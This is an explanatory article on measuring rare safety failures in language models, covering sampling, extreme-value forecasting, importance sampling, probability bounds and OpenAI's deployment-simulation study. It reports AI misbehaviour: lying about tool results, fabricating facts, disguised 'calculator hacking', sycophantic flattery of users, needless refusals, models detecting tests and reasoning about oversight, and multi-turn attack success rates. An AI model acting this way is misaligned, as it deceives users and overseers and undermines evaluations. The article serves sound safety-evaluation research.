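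Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public AI safety benchmark, using five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 3 times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. With three samples per prompt, GPT-OSS and Gemma scored almost the same, at 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 samples per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's replies and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures.

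Broadwater attributes this contrast to the depth of sampling, but depth can't explain it, because taking more samples makes an average more precise without systematically changing it. The scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe reply, 0.5 for one that doesn't clearly refuse and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Under this rule, the replies from the 100-sample runs average about 0.88 for Gemma and about 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The reported three-sample scores are higher by at least six standard errors for Gemma and at least four for GPT-OSS. The two measurements must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how Broadwater scored the replies.

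The extra samples do support the narrower finding that, for all four models, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 samples than after 3. This is expected, because a prompt that fails once in 50 runs on average has a 94% chance of passing all 3 samples but only a 13% chance of passing all 100.

The comparison between the two models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma often avoided a request without explicitly refusing it, which counts as a failure under the judge's instructions, while GPT-OSS sometimes produced gibberish.

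| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful replies and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful replies, unclear refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gibberish is an annoyance in a chat window but could be serious in an automated pipeline, so the right row depends on the product.

Raising the temperature did not reliably make failures more frequent. In a preliminary run with Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main experiment, however, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, and the other three models' rates barely changed. Testers therefore have to use the temperature at which the product will run.

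Repeated sampling is cheap at this scale. Broadwater estimates that sampling each of 225 prompts 50 times would cost $0.95 per model, including grading, compared with $0.06 for three samples each. The estimates from sampling settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

Broadwater converts Gemma's result into 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests. This holds only if traffic consists of those 90 prompts in equal shares. Even for a single prompt, 100 clean replies are compatible with an elicitation probability of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

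### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Sampling alone can't reliably find failures that occur once in a million replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of, for example, 1,000 queries to try to predict how risky the worst of 100,000 will be.

An ordinary test records only whether each reply failed, so 1,000 clean replies all get the same result. The probability of eliciting a failure may still differ by many orders of magnitude between queries, and Jones and colleagues use those differences. To measure the probability of one particular unwanted sentence, they multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which takes a single pass through the network. For a broader target, such as any reply with usable instructions, they sample each query many times and count the replies that match.

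They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The double logarithm matters because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line among the highest scores:

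log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest one should lie near the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives that score, Q, and the formula for ψ turns it back into a probability:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

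p = exp(−exp(−Q))

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01 and the tenth riskiest has one of 0.001. Drawing the line through only these two points gives the following forecast.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
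| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.41. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest would fail about one time in eight, although no query in the test failed nearly that often.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

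The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. If the 1.7 average and the 72% rate cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

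Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they reassure a developer who should be worried. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer who treated its forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about one time in three, rather than the one in twenty expected of a 95% bound.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries at least 100 times each, and they counted any reply containing a telltale keyword as harmful. The average forecast error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably because the probabilities were larger. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful reply in more than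 half of its runs.

A vendor usually cares more about the chance that at least one of n requests fails, when the model answers each once, than about the single worst query. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and calculate it from each query's own elicitation probability instead of one shared failure rate. Their forecasts of it based on 1,000 test queries were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average for simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query was very likely to cause a failure, so fixing the worst prompts would not always remove the danger.

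The method also worked on questions that nobody had designed as attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of that answer were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller when no set of instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

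The procedure assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because the same model generated both sets. The experiments tested the forecasts on more queries but not on new kinds of query, which is easier than forecasting live traffic after release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. They suggest drawing the test queries from past usage or a small beta test.

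Even without any shift, ten points are little data for fitting a line. The paper notes that the forecast depends on which queries happened to be in the test, and it lists error bars as future work. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. If one request in 50,000 arrives in a language the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of them, and the ten highest scores will not reflect the problem.

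All the models in the study date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date. A developer with a newer model could repeat the check with little compute by using 1,000 queries to predict the riskiest of 10,000.

Access to token probabilities greatly reduces the work of testing. Without it, testing 1,000 queries with 100 samples each means grading 100,000 replies. Grading the same number of replies to different requests would give a better estimate of the average failure rate, so repeated sampling is worthwhile mainly when a single very risky request matters more than the average. Jones and colleagues propose reducing the work by abandoning queries early when they are unlikely to rank among the top ten.

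### Sampling where failures concentrate

A tester can also use fewer samples by looking for failures where they are most likely and correcting the count afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply it to school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%.

One study used templates, which are word problems with slots for names and numbers, and created about 100,000 versions of each. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and the study counted a failure only when the most common answer was wrong.

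The failures were spread very unevenly across versions of the same problem. In a problem template about juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7. In another template, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Sampling every version at the same rate wastes most of the samples on problems the model nearly always solves.

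Suppose that 1% of the versions contain the fraction 2/7, and that the model fails on 5% of those and on none of the others. The true failure rate is then 0.05%. A test of 10,000 evenly drawn versions would find about 5 failures, too few for a precise estimate. If half of the 10,000 versions contained 2/7, the test would find about 250. Versions with 2/7 would be 50 times as common as in the even sample, so each failure would count as one-fiftieth, giving 5 failures in 10,000, or 0.05% again. The typical error would drop from about 45% of the estimate to about 6%. Getting the same precision from evenly drawn versions would take roughly 500,000 of them.

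In general, if P(z) is the normal probability of version z and Q(z) its probability in the skewed test, the estimate from N versions is

(1/N) · Σᵢ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Whatever Q is, the estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every version on which the model might fail. A badly chosen Q makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

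Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution, Q. They draw a first batch with all slot values equally likely, then make the values that appear often among the model's failures more likely in the next batch. They repeat this for ten rounds. At the end they mix the original even sampling back in, so that it makes up between 10% and 50% of Q. With 10% mixed in, no failure can count for more than ten times what it would under even sampling.

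The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the template with the 35 × 43 error, when the vote covered 16 answers. When the vote covered only four answers, the saving for the same model and template was 1.06-fold, or almost nothing. Savings for the other pairs of model and template ranged from none to about 17-fold. These figures come from repeatedly sampling from a pool of 16 to 40 stored answers per problem, because fresh answers for every trial would have cost too much.

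Voting over more answers helps because it removes random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, which concentrate on a few inputs. A product that gives each user a single answer doesn't use a vote, and Kim and colleagues accept that their method may work less well there.

The method also needs failures in a batch to adjust its sampling. Kim and colleagues excluded pairs in which failures were too rare to estimate the saving reliably. On one template, they measured failure rates of 0.025% for GPT-OSS, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. These measurements are useful because an ordinary benchmark would hardly separate the models, but the rates are closer to three nines of reliability than to five. Where a million trials produced no failures, they used the standard Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit of 0.00053%.

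Each result describes one family of problems from one template. To reweight the failures, a tester must know how often each input occurs in normal use. Kim and colleagues know this because they chose the distribution. The owner of an internal tool that inserts a product name and an order number into a fixed prompt could get these frequencies from a database, but nobody has them for an open-ended chatbot.

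Importance sampling can also be applied to outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* keeps the query fixed and, as Nazeri and colleagues describe it, samples from unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful replies far more often. Each reply is then weighted according to how likely the original model was to produce it.

### Bounds computed from token probabilities

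A tester who has access to a model's token probabilities can calculate part of the failure probability directly. Nazeri and colleagues do this for one fixed prompt at a time. They represent all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

The full tree is far too large to search, but a partial search gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. If the search finds ten harmful replies whose probabilities add up to one in a million, the probability of a harmful reply to that prompt is at least one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful. They can therefore stop searching a branch at the first harmful token and count the probability of every continuation toward the bound.

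The difficulty is finding the harmful branches. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies that an unrestricted model gave to the prompt, and record the tested model's internal activations on each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search then favours reasonably probable branches whose activations point in this direction. The bound holds even if the direction is misleading, though it is weaker because the search finds less.

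Each of the four experiments uses one prompt that asks for dangerous or illegal help. The table shows the results at temperature 1 when the decoder considers only the ten most likely tokens. The upper bounds come from ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens.

| Subject of the prompt | Model | Computed lower bound | Sampled upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous chemical, for a stated lawful purpose | Phi-4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.26 |
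| A dangerous chemical, for a stated violent purpose | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| Breaking into a computer network | Llama 3.2 3B | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| Robbery | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.10 |

Plain sampling found no harmful replies in these experiments, so its lower bound was zero every time, but the computed bounds prove that harmful replies are possible. If Llama received the prompt in the second row ten million times a day, it would produce at least four harmful replies a day on average. Each experiment covered several temperatures and decoder settings and took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor.

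A vendor who wants to show that a model is safe needs a low upper bound, and this method does not lower it. The upper bound for Phi-4 is so high because 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen sampled replies. The true value could lie anywhere in a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. These bounds can certify only that a model is unsafe, although Nazeri and colleagues call their work safety certification.

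The definition of harm was also crude. In at least three of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms. In the experiment on computer networks, naming a common networking library was enough. The bounds are certain only under this definition. The search also needs a model's internal activations, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

Spieker and colleagues calculate both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an output has a given property. They use a form of probabilistic model checking, which engineers use to verify systems that behave randomly. Their program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, cuts off paths that become too unlikely or too long, and records the total probability it discards. The lower bound is the total probability of the completed paths that have the property. The upper bound adds all the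 discarded probability, as if every discarded path had the property too.

For the best version of the manufacturing model, the probability of a well-formed plan lies between 97.4% and 100% on average. None of the paths the program followed put the manufacturing steps in the wrong order, but the discarded 2.6% could contain such plans, so their probability is at most 2.6%. About 115 samples with no wrongly ordered plans would give a similar bound, though only at 95% confidence.

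Spieker and colleagues can describe a whole population of inputs instead of one prompt because there are so few possible part descriptions. They calculated the share of test parts for which the model has at least a 90% probability of writing a correctly ordered plan. A version trained on 15% of the data scored 100% on the ordinary accuracy test, yet only 58% of the parts met this standard. With 50% of the data, all the parts met it. For two of the better-trained versions, the share stayed at 97% or more up to temperature 1 and dropped sharply at 1.3. An operator could use such results to choose a temperature before release.

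Spieker and colleagues found the method much less precise on a larger model, which writes chemical formulas as text and has 87 million parameters and about 2,700 possible tokens. Building the tree for one short prompt took about eight minutes on a laptop, and checking it took another 43 seconds. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the program found no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, the lower bound on the probability of a valid molecule averaged 8%, and the discarded probability puts the upper bound at about 84%.

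Those outputs were at most 20 tokens long. A chatbot's reply may be hundreds of tokens long, with each token drawn from a vocabulary dozens of times larger, so the discarded share would soon cover almost everything. The approach is better suited to a model with short outputs in a narrow format, such as one that assigns each customer message to a department.

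## Pre-release forecasts checked against live traffic

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose or generated the prompts, so the results depend on how closely those prompts match real use. A company that already runs a popular assistant can avoid much of this problem by testing its next model on conversations from the current one. It can forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then measure the actual rate after release. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series and published the results in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which calls the method deployment simulation.

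### Replaying old conversations

The procedure starts with a uniform random sample of the messages that users sent to the current model. The new model writes a reply to each message, given the conversation up to that point. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then finalise the instructions for a set of graders, which are language models that label replies. The share of replies with each label becomes the forecast. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies.

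In the formula p = Σ q(x) · e(x), the replay takes q from recent traffic and measures e for the new model, so it relies on users continuing to ask for similar things.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The data come only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The study also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. The results therefore don't cover a company's own support bot or a user who uploads a medical record.

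The graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly concern honesty, such as fabricating facts or lying about what a tool returned. Because the same graders measured both the forecast and the outcome, their mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. If a grader misses half of all fabrications before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

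### Which behaviours became more common

OpenAI already had a test for nine of the content categories called Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Three new releases and nine categories give 27 cases for comparing the methods. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that Williams and colleagues analysed retrospectively.

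Three of the older test's six errors concern support for extremism. All four models scored 0.0% unsafe on those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In live use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the replay's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the older test.

Neither method did much better than guessing in the other 14 cases, where rates changed less. The replay was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9. Both also got one large change wrong. They predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

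### How close the forecast rates were

The replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
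|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though that rate tripled. Its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was far below the previous model's rate, but the behaviour became three times as common. At ten million replies a day, the forecast implies 170 cases a day and the live rate implies 3,520.

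All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a company deciding whether to release.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91. This overstates how well the forecasts work, because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

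Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the claim that the replay would beat this simple baseline, and the data don't support it. They scored each forecast p against the live count, K labelled replies out of N:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the live count less surprising. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about 66% of the time. The calculator-hacking error accounts for much of the replay's deficit, but even without that error the average would slightly favour the baseline.

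The replay had a smaller error than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the replay, because the baseline is a forecast of no change and is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

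### What the developers knew on release day

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before they could know the results. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the live results. They then found two errors in the baseline data. In one, GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline that assumes unchanged rates look worse than it was.

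| Version of the analysis | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before inspecting the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts in the first row could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they don't show a statistically significant advantage over either alternative at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved replay because the method was improved before the outcomes were examined. Williams and colleagues accept that the corrected result in the last row doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

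### The replay environment and the changing traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own live traffic. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / live rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / live rate)

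In the first ratio, only the conversations differ, while the model and the replay software stay the same. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any systematic difference must come from the replay environment. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was replay software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed this, but the paper includes no new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much the fix helped.

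A developer can look for this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the result with that model's live rates. If a behaviour occurs 11 times per 100,000 replies in live use but twice per 100,000 in the replay, the forecast of that behaviour for the next model is probably unreliable.

The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but the models tested were successive chat models from one company, released a few months apart. A model with a new tool or much better abilities may attract requests that nobody sent to its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn against applying their result to such models.

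Misbehaviour rates also drifted while a single model was in service. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and found that the median category's rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models. Replacing the model mattered more only for the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users aren't the only possible cause. Whatever the cause, a statistical bound measured in a model's first week may not hold two months later, even if the model is never replaced.

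The forecasts used conversations from a long period to even out seasonal effects. Given the drift, using only the most recent weeks would probably have produced better forecasts.

### Behaviours nobody was tracking

A forecast covers only the behaviours on the list, so Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's live replies. They derived this threshold by assuming that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

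The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live traffic. Like the rule of three, this result puts an upper bound on how often an unseen behaviour occurs, but it also assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times. At ten million replies a day, a behaviour just below the bound would still occur about 286 times a day.

The evidence that a replay can reveal new behaviours before release comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these models. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, but the behaviour was fairly common and they had already known about it for months.

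OpenAI doesn't expect the replay to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At ten million replies a day, a failure at that rate would affect 50 replies daily. Testing for rarer failures requires red teaming, samples weighted toward risky conversations, or extreme-value forecasting, which has larger errors.

### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when a model uses tools. The files and websites from the original conversation may have changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm its developers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate each tool's response. They tried this on about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions.

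To check how realistic the simulations were, the developers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. The developers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so another model might still spot the difference. OpenAI's later post, *How we measure alignment*, acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial.

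### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's logs. To see how well an outside auditor could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor also can't read the models' private reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

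These results are good given how old the conversations are, and they suggest that an auditor could detect large differences between models. But the auditor couldn't verify the forecasts afterwards, because the live rates are private too. Limited time is another obstacle. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its public release.

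No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's forecasts. The nearest comparison comes from Nubank, a digital bank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The simulations used language models to play the customers instead of replaying old chats. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

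A model judge scored 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations per version on five kinds of failure, including errors in reissuing cards. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, and its scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, in which a model played the customer with less planning, ranked the best version last.

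The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In real chats, 89% of customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% in the simulation. Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulator only to decide which versions to try with real customers, and it may be good enough for that. In a live trial, a new agent they developed with the simulator resolved a larger share of cases without human help than the old one, by 4.9 percentage points. This result is useful to a bank, but the trial tested product quality and provides little evidence about rare safety failures.

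### Whether the model recognises the test

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's detection that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, no matter how many prompts the testers use.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, each in a fresh session, and asked whether they came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests included competition mathematics, coding tasks and scenarios that give a model an opportunity to deceive or cheat. GPT-5.2 seems to have identified most of them by obvious features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py.

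These figures show that a model can identify the tests when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested while it works or acts differently as a result. Two further measurements come closer to testing this by using monitors that read the model's reasoning.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
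| Live traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could tell that the mathematics problems were a test but almost never reasoned about oversight while solving them. The 26.8% rate for scheming comes mostly from one set of scenarios about sabotaging safety research, which made up more than half of the sample and had a rate of 44%. The monitors also judged, from the model's written reasoning, that reasoning about oversight influenced its decisions far more in the alignment tests than in live traffic. To measure that influence directly, researchers would have to give the model the same task with and without the features that reveal a test and compare its behaviour.

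The replay may have beaten Challenging Prompts because those prompts overrepresent the situations in which older models failed. Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the difference, because Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are, though people usually worry about the opposite. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in live use. OpenAI thinks the gap depends partly on what a model infers the test is about.

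Anthropic has measured how often test awareness appears to shape a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs of awareness connect to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's failure rates up or down.

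METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. METR also listed some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

### One reply or a whole conversation

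Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, starts from the point that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" only means that it scored better on a particular set of tests. Anthropic's advice is about how to design better tests, whereas OpenAI's study is about where to find the prompts.

A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it fails a person in crisis who needs support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful compliance, check model graders against human experts, and publish the statistical uncertainty. Results can also change with details such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question.

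Anthropic also objects to tests with only one prompt and one reply, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard describes an example in which a user builds up a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

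Counting a conversation as failed if any reply is inappropriate gives a higher failure rate than counting individual replies. If each of five replies has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, 9.6% of conversations fail. The ranking of models may change too. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models and found that attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time with one prompt, and between 8% and 88% of the time when the attacker could adapt over several turns. It concluded that a model's single-prompt rate does not reliably predict its multi-turn rate.

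Williams and colleagues, by contrast, simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. The two findings are compatible, because most ChatGPT users aren't attackers, and the replayed conversations may already contain many turns. But the current model wrote all the earlier replies in those conversations. If it refused a request and the user gave up, the replay can't show whether the new model would have complied on a second or third attempt.

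## Case reports of failures that testing missed or caught

A case report traces one failure to its cause, whereas benchmarks and forecasts count failures. Whether more testing would have prevented a failure depends on its cause, which a case report can reveal.

| Cause | What happened before release | Effect of more tests of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rare sample | Testers tried this kind of request, and the model happened to reply acceptably | A better chance of seeing the failure |
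| Untested kind of request | Testers never tried anything like it | None |
| Serving fault | Testers used servers or settings that worked differently from the live ones | None |
| Missing requirement | No test counted the behaviour as a failure | None |
| Overruled warning | Someone noticed the problem, and the company released the model anyway | Little, unless the new evidence is harder to dismiss |

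One failure can have several of these causes. Four well-documented failures reached users between 2022 and 2026, and in a fifth case, tests stopped a release.

### An update that test users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy.

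OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company had run, including automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test that gave the new model to a small group of real users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

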